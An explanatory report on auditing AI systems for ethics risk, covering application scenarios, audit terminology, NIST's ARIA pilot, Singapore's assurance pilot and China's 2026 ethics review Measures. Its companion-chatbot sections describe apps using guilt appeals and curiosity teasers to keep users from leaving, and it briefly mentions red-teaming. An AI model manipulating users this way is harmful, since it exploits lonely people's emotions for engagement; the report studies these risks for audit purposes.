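# Auditing AI for ethics risk: assessment by application scenario, general-purpose tools and the credibility of third-party audits

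## What an ethics risk audit is and who carries it out

In an ethics risk audit, auditors examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria fixed beforehand and report whether the system may harm or wrong people. Companies audit their own systems, customers audit their suppliers, and outside bodies audit both. Some audits are now compulsory. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. China's 2026 measures on AI ethics review call for general-purpose audit tools and assessment by application scenario. An application scenario is a specified use of a system, including the sector, the task, the users, the people affected, and the expected good and bad effects. The use matters because the same system can be harmless in one scenario and wrong in another.

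### One model in three uses

The ethics risks of a language model depend on how it is used. An employer might license a model to rank job applicants, a health service might license the same one for triage, telling patients how urgently they need care, and an app company might license it to act as a companion that chats with lonely people.

In hiring, the main worry is unequal treatment. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name, and asked whether each applicant should get a call back. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points. No single applicant could notice gaps this small, because they appear only across thousands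 of decisions.

In triage the danger is a missed emergency. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had sent only about 48% of emergencies to an emergency department, along with about 10% of the patients who did not need one. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, was in fact good at telling urgent cases from the rest. When the researchers told it to count a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and needless referrals did not rise. Much of the shortfall, then, came from a weighting of errors that nobody had stated. (Not all of it did, and the team could not reproduce the commercial service exactly.)

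An AI companion can harm its user without malfunctioning. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found guilt appeals, teasers and similar tactics in 37% of the replies. In their experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. Other harms develop more slowly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, found emotional dependence alongside relational harm 25 times, and one participant felt sad about confiding in a machine because they had no one else.

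These studies tested different models, so they cannot by themselves show that the same model behaves well in one use and badly in another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it tested eight models for bias across nine uses. Low bias in one use was a poor predictor of bias in another. GPT-4.1, for example, ranked third of the eight in recruitment but last on one of the mental-health tests.

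### Ethics risk and its neighbours

Ethics risk is the possibility that developing or using an AI system harms or wrongs people. People can be wronged through unfair treatment or loss of dignity even when there is no measurable damage. For example, an applicant whom a hiring model marks down because of her name has been wronged even if she finds a better job the next day.

Technical failure, security risk and breach of law often accompany ethics risk, but each can occur without it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluation method on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm. If such a tool tags a file wrongly, that is a technical failure, but usually a clerk fixes the tag and nobody is wronged.

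*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI developers, defines security roughly as the protection of a system and its data against theft, intrusion and tampering. A thief who copies the résumé ranker's files has breached its security, but the ranker still ranks applicants exactly as before, and the employer has not necessarily broken any rule.

An employer can break the law even if the tool it uses to rank applicants works well and treats everyone alike. New York's hiring rules bar auditors with a financial interest in the companies that make or use the tool, so an employer violates them if its only auditor owns shares in the vendor.

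The companion's guilt appeal is the opposite case. The software does what its makers want, no intruder is involved, and the appeal would still be wrong even if a court found every message lawful.

How much a technical failure matters ethically depends on how the system is used. An outage in the document tagger slows the firm's work. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user described having a panic attack on waking to find the site down.

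### Assessment, review, audit, assurance and certification

People in this field use five terms for judging AI systems, often interchangeably, but the activities they describe differ in when they happen, what they measure the system against, and what they produce.

| Term | When | Against what | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | At any time | Any standard, or none fixed in advance | A structured judgement, such as a list of risks or an impact level |
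| Ethics review | Usually before or during development | The ethical principles and rules that bind the committee | A committee's decision on whether the project may go ahead |
| Audit | At any time, once there is something to examine | Criteria stated before the work begins | A reported finding on those criteria |
| Assurance | Throughout the system's life | The properties people expect of the system and of the way its makers built it | Justified confidence for others, usually through reports and repeated checks |
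| Certification | After an audit or similar evaluation | The requirements of a standard, law or scheme | A third party's formal statement of the result |

An audit is one kind of assessment, and *Frontier AI Auditing* also uses the terms this way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires an audit to reach a determinate outcome that other people can act on, whereas a risk assessment can be open-ended. By that standard, the method in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) is an assessment but not an audit. Evaluators fill in surveys about an AI application, a matrix turns the answers into an impact level, and each level has its own recommendations, but there is no pass or fail. An audit can also check whether a risk assessment has been done. The criteria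 that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York's hiring law include a check that the auditee (the organisation under audit) has completed its own.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an "audit". Kim and colleagues reserve the term for work that examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults. They call their own method "assurance" because it also examines how the system is built, covers the whole life cycle and aims at improvement, but they acknowledge that other researchers call much the same thing an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, uses "audit" to cover company practices as well as systems, both during and after development. An older disagreement is between professions. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly mean a battery of tests on a system's inputs and outputs, while people outside the technical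 community mean a broader check on whether the system adheres to professed norms and regulations.

In this report, an audit may examine outcomes, processes or both, before or after launch, as long as it has stated criteria and ends in a finding. This broad usage agrees with *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The standard lists management systems and processes among the things that can be audited and requires only that the requirements be specified first. Kim and colleagues have a point about audits that stop at a model's outputs, but the problem calls for better audits and hardly justifies dropping the word. "Assurance" keeps its wider sense, which includes audits.

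### First, second and third parties

The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" describe an assessor's relationship to the system. ISO/IEC defines a first party as the provider of the thing being assessed, a second party as someone with a user's interest in it, and a third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. For the résumé ranker, the vendor's test team is a first party, the employer who checks the product before buying it is a second party, and a university laboratory with no stake in the vendor or the employer is a third party.

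Consultants are hard to place in this scheme because sources classify them differently. If the vendor hires a firm to examine the ranker, and the firm acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC counts the work as first-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, would call the same firm a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls anyone the auditee hires an "external auditor" and reserves "third party" for auditors it does not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on audits in the United States, notes that some people would call the hired consultant a third party, while others would doubt that the work is external oversight at all because the vendor pays for it.

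Regulators are also hard to classify. ISO/IEC names regulators who protect consumers as an example of organisations that represent user interests, which makes them second parties. But ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits.

In this report, a third party is an assessor who does not build, sell or use the system. A regulator normally qualifies. A hired firm also qualifies if the auditee does not control its work. The fee does not disqualify the firm, but it strongly affects how much anyone should trust the result. A colleague from another department does not qualify, although they might under the definition in Kim and colleagues, which requires only that assessors come from outside the team responsible for the system.

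### The steps of an audit

ISO's guidelines run from planning through evidence and findings to a report and a follow-up. Lam and colleagues, who have performed audits under the New York law, describe a similar sequence for AI. Applied to the résumé ranker it goes like this:

1. Scope. The auditor and the auditee settle which system, which version and which use the audit covers, often through a questionnaire or interviews. A ranker for entry-level office jobs and the same ranker for surgeons are two different objects.

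2. Criteria. The auditor states the conditions that the ranker must meet, in terms that evidence can settle. "Treats applicants fairly" is too vague. "Calls back paired applicants at rates within one percentage point of each other" will do, whatever one thinks of the number. For audits in general, NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, begins its list of questions with whether the system is fit for purpose in its intended, likely or actual setting.

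3. Evidence. The auditor either tests the ranker directly, for instance with paired résumés, or checks tests that the auditee has run, for instance by watching staff redo a calculation. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on the second approach. It costs less at scale, and it spares auditors from grading their own tests, but they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

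4. Finding. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points fails a one-point limit and passes a three-point limit, so the same measurement supports opposite findings, and much of an audit's real work lies in step 2.

5. Report. Lam and colleagues want the public to see whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The auditee may correct factual errors first. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow a full version for the company's board and a redacted one for outsiders, and asks the auditor to state the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

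6. Follow-up. Someone checks that the auditee has repaired the faults, and that the system in use is still the one the auditor saw. This is no formality. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names in 2023 to favouring Black names in 2024 to no significant gap in 2026. An employer who switches from one of them to another is running a ranker that the old finding does not describe.

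Certification may come after the report. ISO/IEC uses "certification" only for a statement that the object meets its requirements, but in Lam and colleagues' scheme a certificate can also record a failure.

### A general tool or a fitted assessment

An ethics risk audit can use a general tool or an assessment designed for a single use, and it is hard to get the advantages of both. A general tool applies the same questionnaire or test suite to every system, so it is cheap to repeat and gives comparable results. An assessment designed for a single use can look for the ethical problems that matter in that use.

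Checking a widely used model once is efficient because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, a safety improvement in the model reaches every product built on it. The same proposal accepts that such audits need to be paired with assessments of specific uses. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, go further and argue that auditing the model alone is insufficient, because some risks arise only when the model interacts with other components and its surroundings. Of the 58 documents they reviewed on audits that look beyond the model, 34.5% concerned healthcare and 12.1% hiring. Another 31.0% were not tied to any application, although one would expect this group to lean towards particular settings.

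A general tool cannot supply the right weighting of missed emergencies against needless referrals in triage. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single weighting is correct everywhere, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. A universal pass mark would impose one site's weighting on all the others.

One compromise is to standardise the audit procedure and leave its content open. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), written for audits of online platforms under European law, proposes a single process that first, second and third parties can all follow. The process uses concrete risk scenarios to define what "mental well-being" means on a given platform and where to look for damage to it. The steps are then comparable across audits, but the results are not, because each scenario uses its own measure.

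Using the same measure for every application, by contrast, can miss harms specific to one of them. Swapping names or other marks of identity works in hiring and in medicine, and Mekky and colleagues do it in both. The same test could be run on the companion app, but it would find no gap if the app used the same guilt-tripping on every user who tried to leave, whatever their name.

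## The application scenario as the unit of assessment

An assessor can catch the companion app's appeals to guilt only if they know beforehand that the software is a companion, that lonely people use it, and that those people will eventually want to log off. An application scenario records facts like these. Writing one is difficult because the writer has to decide how much detail is enough and whose knowledge to draw on.

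### Scenarios, use cases and prompts

In the financial services sector, a bank can use a language model to draft credit memos, the documents that set out the case for or against a loan. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) would call this a use case, meaning an application of AI to a specific business need with a measurable outcome. A scenario is one particular version of the use case, such as a model that writes standardised memos on small-business loans from alternative data sources and simplified financial figures. A test prompt is a single message that a tester sends to the system, such as "Summarise this bakery's accounts for the last two years". Thousands of other prompts would fit the same scenario.

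"Scenario" has other meanings too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a causal path from a hazard to a harm. For example, the model invents a debt, the loan officer does not check, and the bakery loses its loan. An application scenario usually contains many such paths among its bad effects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the word more loosely, treating "scenario" and "task" as synonyms in the glossary to a trial of AI applications.

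### How much detail a scenario needs

A use case is often too broad to reveal ethics risks. Choong and colleagues list two tools under "internal call center support": one analyses how well agents perform, and the other spots chances to sell callers something extra. The performance tool can wrong an employee whose bad month had an innocent cause, and the sales tool can wrong a customer who called because she could not pay her bill. An assessor who considered only the use case might just test whether the software finds the right help page.

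Somebody has to write, check and test every scenario, so more detail is not always better. A workable rule is to split a scenario if the two halves differ in who could be harmed, how they could be harmed, or how much error is tolerable. For example, a meal planner for people who dislike nuts and one for people allergic to them may run on identical software, but they need separate scenarios because a mistake could kill someone with an allergy. Lunch and dinner don't differ in these ways, so giving them separate scenarios would only add work.

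The rule is slightly circular, because an assessor must already know something about the risks to see where to split. The assessor can therefore work in rounds, starting with a coarse scenario, looking for risks, and splitting the scenario where they diverge. Choong and colleagues concede that how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison of their results is an open research question.

### From six use cases to 107 scenarios

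Choong and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University have published the most explicit method for writing scenarios. It starts with a worksheet in six parts: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad), and the indicators for judging performance. "Users" include indirect users, such as loan applicants, who may never use the system themselves but are affected by its results. The team tried the worksheet with experts in healthcare, online content moderation and intelligence analysis before settling on finance.

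They then interviewed 17 experts from US financial services, in groups of two to four from the same organisation, usually for an hour. Some came from the country's largest financial institutions. The researchers asked for each group's "top" uses of AI without defining the term, and the experts took it to mean the uses with the biggest potential gains, often in productivity or efficiency. The interviews produced six use cases: cyber defence, help for software developers, aggregating financial-crime cases, filing suspicious activity reports, credit memos, and internal call-centre support.

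A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expanded these into scenarios in three stages, and two researchers checked everything it wrote.

1. The model received the name of the use case, the sector and the impacts that the experts had mentioned, and wrote titles with one-sentence descriptions. The researchers checked that each was realistic and different from the rest.

2. From the approved titles it wrote the direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics. NIST's list of generative AI risks served as a checklist, so that no scenario covered only the obvious dangers.

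3. Finally it wrote a narrative, which is a short story about someone using the system, and an objective for the testers. The testers in this case would be red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The researchers checked the output between stages because every later element depends on the title and description. If the output was inconsistent, they changed their instructions and ran the stage again. This produced 107 scenarios, or about 18 per use case. Some are similar. For example, monitoring employees for insider threats appears under both cyber defence and financial crime.

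To judge whether a scenario is ready for use, the team wrote a rubric with eight headings. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the narrative gives testers enough context, what the objective assumes about an attacker, whose perspective is missing, and which risks might be invisible from where the reviewers stand. The rubric is still a draft. The team has not formally tested it with experts or decided whether some headings should count for more than others. (In the published list of guiding questions, those on the quality of the red-teaming objective simply repeat those on the relevance of the use case.)

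The method's main weakness for assessing ethics risk is its choice of informants. The researchers interviewed people who work for or with lenders, and the final reviewers also came from the financial sector. The experts described only internal uses. They stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, and Choong and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to discuss customer-facing systems at all. Customers do appear during the expansion, for instance in a scenario where AI writes memos on personal loans and mortgages, but that scenario lists the loan applicant only under "indirect users".

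The definition of a use case also favours business because it requires a measurable outcome. That suits a bank that wants faster memos, but some wrongs have no measurable effect. Several experts asked for a separate field for risks and how to reduce them. The team declined, arguing that "expected impacts" already covers risks and that the organisation's wider risk management should handle reducing them. That is reasonable for a short worksheet, but it lets a hurried expert write "possible bias" without giving any detail.

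### The worksheet for a companion chatbot

Choong and colleagues intend the worksheet for any sector. For the companion app it might look like this:

| Part of the worksheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | A generative model plays a friend or partner in open-ended chat, for a monthly fee |
| Sector | Consumer apps, on the border of mental health |
| Direct users | Lonely adults, and teenagers whether or not the terms of use admit them |
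| Indirect users | Relatives and friends, and anyone whose secrets the user passes on to the app |
| Intended outcomes | For the user, company and comfort. For the firm, subscriptions and time spent in the app |
| Positive impacts | Someone to talk to at night, and practice in talking about feelings |
| Negative impacts | Guilt appeals when the user tries to leave, emotional dependence, distress when the service is down, less time with other people |
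| Indicators and metrics | Share of goodbyes that meet with a guilt appeal, loneliness after three months against a comparison group, distress during outages, minutes of use per day |

Two entries conflict because the firm wants users to spend more time in the app, while an auditor may see that time as a sign of dependence. If the firm completed the worksheet alone, it would probably list time in the app only as a measure of success.

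The next step is to turn the use case into scenarios. One could be titled "Leaving after a long evening chat". In the narrative, a recently divorced man has been talking to his companion for two hours, and at twenty to midnight he writes that he has an early shift. The testers' objective is to find out whether the app uses guilt or curiosity to keep him there. The test prompt is "Right, I'm off to bed." If they sent this to the underlying model with no character to play and no history, the testers would learn little from the reply, because the guilt appeal might come from the app's instructions and the two hours of talk.

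A fifteen-year-old using the system on a school night is a separate scenario under the rule above, because less pressure is acceptable and parents are also affected. The worksheet gives no likelihood or severity for any of these effects, so an assessor can use it to identify effects to examine but not to rank them.

### Incidents, workshops and rewritten tests

Experts describe the uses they know and the failures they expect. A second source is the record of what has already gone wrong. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that matches new AI products with past incidents. It holds 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI failures and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new software. GPT-4o sorts every product and incident along eight dimensions, including the type of technology, the application domain,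 the deployment setting and the target users. The system then computes a relevance score for each pair:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text · similarity + b)

Here each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that dimension and 0 otherwise, and "similarity" measures how alike the two descriptions are. The βs are learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with an invented account of how something similar could happen to the new product.

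The system can match an application to an incident from a different sector. It matched a digital wallet that stores receipts to an incident in which users of Character AI, a companion service, could see other people's private conversations. A simpler method that compared only the wording of descriptions matched the wallet to a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the system's match to the simpler method's in 212 of 246 comparisons. This result should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o also supplied the relevance ratings on which Tang and colleagues trained the system, although a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 sampled pairs.

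In a trial with 21 students and researchers familiar with AI, participants rated their risk plans higher after using the system. There was no control group, so an hour or two of thinking about risk might have raised the ratings as much. The more informative feedback was that the system should consider vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards, since an incident about missing consent hardly applies to a company that already obtains it. Tang and colleagues added 13 dimensions in response. In the retrained model, the deployment setting carried the most weight, just ahead of the application domain, and the type of technology fell from first to third. The differences in weight are small, but they fit the view that how a product is used matters at least as much as what is inside it.

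Incident records omit harms that nobody reports. No applicant will report a small gap in callbacks, and journalists have no event to write about when a user slowly drifts away from friends. The records also contain few precedents for a new kind of product.

Workshops with affected people can bring out some of this. Users can describe harms that a bank's or vendor's expert may never think of, such as the panic attack the companion user had after waking to find the site down. Rejected applicants might care less about error rates than about having nobody to ask for a reason. But workshops would miss the callback gap too, and people who have withdrawn from others to talk to an app may be unlikely to attend.

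A third approach starts from existing tests and adds the missing context. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, took 1,188 items from 19 public safety tests and reworded each one in several ways. They also had a language model place each item in a simulated deployment, with a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model), invented documents, an earlier conversation and pressure to get the task done. The harmful request then appears in the middle of ordinary work.

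The rewriting sometimes changes which harm an item tests. A human rater with no advance knowledge of the details of the method's output compared a sample of rewritten items with the originals and found the same underlying harm in 83% of them. The share was lowest for harmful manipulation, so rewriting is least dependable for the companion's main risk. Emmerson and colleagues start with harms already included in tests, so their method makes tests of known harms more realistic but does not find new ones.

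For the companion, an assessor would identify leaked conversations from incidents, outages from a workshop, and requests for dangerous advice from rewritten tests. An assessor who can use only one method should at least know which of these risks it is likely to miss.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

Once a scenario is found, someone has to test a system in it. NIST tried this in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to which five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The pilot had three tasks: a TV guide that must not give away plots, a meal planner that must respect diets and allergies, and a travel planner that must stick to facts.

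Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that each task is deliberately harmless and stands in for a more serious risk. A plot twist represents private or dangerous information, the meal planner represents systems that serve some groups worse than others, and the travel planner represents false information stated confidently. NIST could therefore test whether an application keeps information secret without using anyone's private data.

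Every application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts to check that the application did what its makers claimed. The meal planner, for example, received eight messages about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, adapted for dietary needs such as vegetarianism, a nut allergy and coeliac disease. In red teaming, testers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people planned a meal or trip of their own and then filled in a questionnaire.

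Annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. Although the rules were simple, NIST counts 111 of the 741 uncalibrated judgements on whether an application had broken a rule as "unable to determine".

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based on 196 sessions whose participants included 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. The scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. Each column covers a different application doing a different task, so scores can be compared only within a column.

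| Type of test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

On scripted prompts, the travel planner looked almost faultless and the meal planner looked poor, but with human users the travel planner did worse and the meal planner did much better. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may handle isolated scripted messages badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. They could not tell which was correct. The meal planner's poor score on scripted prompts rests on a small sample, but it became the application's overall score because the overall score is the worst of the three.

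The TV guide gives some support to the idea that users miss faults. The median field tester reported no spoilers, a score of 0, but annotators who read the same kind of session gave rule-breaking a score of 3.26. Part of the gap may arise because the annotators also counted withholding harmless information as rule-breaking. But viewers who have not seen an episode cannot easily recognise a spoiler for it, and people wronged by an AI system often cannot easily tell that they have been wronged.

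ARIA is good evidence that the way of testing can change the verdict on an application within one task, but much weaker evidence about ethics risk. The pilot scored only validity and reliability, and its stand-ins remove the stakes, which largely explain why leaking medical records is worse than leaking a plot ending. Nobody has yet shown that an application that protects plot twists will also protect patients' records. Schwartz and colleagues state that ARIA is for research, not for oversight or certification.

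NIST has since turned to helping others run their own evaluations. In August 2026 it opened a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon for public comment until 6 October (NIST, 2026). UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes the framework as a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around the real-world risks and aims of their own systems. In September NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

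### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications that were already in use or about to be. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot with IMDA in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot covered ten industries and nine geographies, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

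AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules for testing. Each application had to include at least one language or multi-modal model. It had to be live or intended for launch, which ruled out demonstrations. The testers had to examine its technical performance, not whether the company had followed a process. They had to test the whole application, whether or not they also tested the model inside it. They also had to come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application.

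The foundation gives two reasons for testing applications. The first is context, since a hospital can tolerate far less made-up information from a model than an internal helpdesk can. The second is complexity. A company connects the model to its own data and older software, and each connection can fail even if the model does not. Two companies could therefore build one safe product and one unsafe product on the same model, even if it behaved identically in every use.

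The organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to an article on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Choong and colleagues also had people carry out checks between the stages of their expansion, although they expect better models to make some of those checks unnecessary.

The pilot's results, published in May 2025, informed the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit's first version covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. These are sensible priorities for a company about to launch a chatbot, but they leave out unfair treatment and emotional dependence. A résumé ranker biased towards certain names could do well on all four. A test can therefore use a real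 application and still miss its ethics risks if the list of risks was not drawn from that application.

The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a successor that continues to pair companies with testers. It opened in July 2025 and was still running in 2026. It aims to lower barriers to adoption, inform standards and build a market for testing.

### Uses that nobody listed

The argument for starting from use rests on two claims. The first is that who can be harmed or wronged depends on the use, as with the employee and the caller in the call centre example. The second is that how much error people should accept also depends on the use, as in the nut allergy example. If both claims are right, auditors cannot tell from findings about a model alone whether a product built on it is ethically acceptable.

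But a general-purpose model has uses that nobody has listed. A person can use an office assistant as a confidant without telling its maker or the employer who pays for it. Lists also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o classified 1% of the products that Tang and colleagues collected from May 2023 to October 2024 as autonomous agents, and 18% of those added between November 2024 and June 2026. Choong and colleagues accept that a complete and current list would be exceedingly difficult to keep, and laws that list uses have the same problem. If assessment must start from use, it seems that the least expected uses, which may be the most dangerous, will not be assessed.

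The method partly avoids this problem because it does not need a complete list of uses. Choong and colleagues offer a repeatable procedure with examples and leave each organisation to apply it to its own uses. The employer with the résumé ranker has to consider only what the model does to applicants, not everything it could do. If the employer starts to use the ranker for promotions, it writes a new scenario. Organisations can also reuse some work from other sectors, since many sectors have call centres and software developers.

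Every test assumes some use of the model, so leaving the use unspecified does not solve the problem either. A bare prompt represents a user with no history writing to a model with no instructions from a company. ARIA's scripted messages represented a particular sort of cook, and the meal planner's score changed when real people used it for their own meals. If an assessor does not write down the scenario, readers of the result cannot tell which one was tested.

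This reply works less well for a general chatbot that millions of people use for whatever they like, because no deployer has chosen a purpose and so nobody can complete the worksheet. It makes sense to test the model for dangers that recur across many uses, such as help with weapons, and to watch what people do with it. ARIA did the second on a small scale by giving field testers a "free play" session before each set task, in which they could ask about any topic. Running such sessions on a much larger scale could show assessors which scenarios to write next. Until someone has written and tested a scenario for a particular use, assessors have no finding about that use and should not treat a good result elsewhere as one.

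## How Chinese and European rules sort AI by use

The European Union's AI Act lists uses that it bans and others that it treats as high-risk, and a company has to check whether its product is on the lists. No such list stays complete for long. China's 2026 rules on ethics review list only three kinds of project. For everything else, a developer describes what the system is for, and a committee, usually the developer's own, decides whether the work may go ahead.

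### A triage project under China's Measures

The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) are dated 20 March 2026. Ten government departments issued them jointly, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They cover AI research, development and related activities in China that may pose ethics risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Institute of Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the Chinese text, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has an unofficial English translation.

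Suppose a Chinese company wants to build a triage assistant. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. If the company has no committee, or its committee lacks the expertise, the application goes to a service centre, a specialised body that provincial or national authorities may set up to review projects for a client. The application has three parts:

1. A project plan, with the funding, the algorithms, the sources of data, the test methods, and the expected fields of application and groups of users.

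2. An assessment of the ethics risks, with plans for monitoring them, preventing them and handling emergencies.

3. A signed promise to respect AI ethics and research integrity.

The committee then chooses a procedure based on the likelihood and severity of the risks. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can review the project. If they disagree or have doubts, it moves to the full procedure. In a public emergency, the committee normally has 72 hours for its review. The Measures give no scale for likelihood or severity, whereas Canada's government scores the answers to a questionnaire. A triage error can kill someone, so this project should get the full procedure, which is a meeting of at least five members with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

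Article 15 lists six matters for the committee to examine. The Measures are no more specific than the middle column below, and the right column gives examples of questions a committee could ask about triage.

| Matter | What the committee considers | A question about the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | How many missed emergencies are acceptable in return for quicker answers? |
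| Fairness | Choice of training data, system design, and measures against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithm | Does it underrate symptoms that older patients describe vaguely? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness in unusual conditions, users' power to intervene, and plans for monitoring and emergencies | Can a nurse overrule it? |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and potential risks | Do patients learn that it misses some emergencies? |
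| Traceable responsibility | Logs covering data, algorithms and models, and the qualifications of staff | Can the hospital reconstruct why it told someone to stay at home? |
| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage and use | Who can read what patients type? |

The committee has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. (Geopolitechs translates the last option, 修改后再审, as "approval after modification", but the Chinese means "review again after modification".) An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee or centre. If it finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days.

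After approval, the project leader has to report changes in the risks. The committee reviews the project again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it. This matters for triage, because a hospital changes the ethics risk even if it changes only how the software weighs missed emergencies against needless referrals.

### Three kinds of project for outside experts

An annex to the Measures lists the projects that need a further check, called expert re-examination, after the committee's or centre's first approval. They are the development of:

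- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health
- models, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

Enterprises and institutions directly under the central government apply for re-examination to the relevant ministry or department, and everyone else applies to the provincial authorities. A panel of experts has 30 days to judge whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. The committee bases its final decision on the panel's judgement, then follows up about every six months. The authorities may delegate the re-examination to a service centre, but not to one that reviewed the project.

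The triage assistant belongs in the third group if it is "highly autonomous", a phrase that the Measures do not define. A version that answers patients directly probably qualifies, while one that offers suggestions to a nurse probably doesn't, so two products built on the same model could face different procedures. The Measures therefore sort AI by use, though into very broad categories. The résumé ranker fits none of the three groups, no matter how many people it rejects, unless a lost job counts as a risk to health.

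Under Article 26, a project can skip expert re-examination if it already faces registration, filing or approval under China's rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, and if those procedures also cover compliance with ethics requirements. It still needs the committee's review. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

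The exemption could cover much of the second group. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou [解, 任 and 周], 2026), providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape or mobilise public opinion already have to file them with the authorities. Whether these providers are exempt from expert review depends on how much weight ethics carries in that filing. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in the Measures requires this.

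### What "explore" commits anyone to

The ideas of general audit tools and assessment by application scenario both come from Article 6. The article includes a commitment to "strengthen" research and development of general-purpose tools for risk management, assessment and audit, but only to "explore" (探索) ethics risk assessment based on application scenarios.

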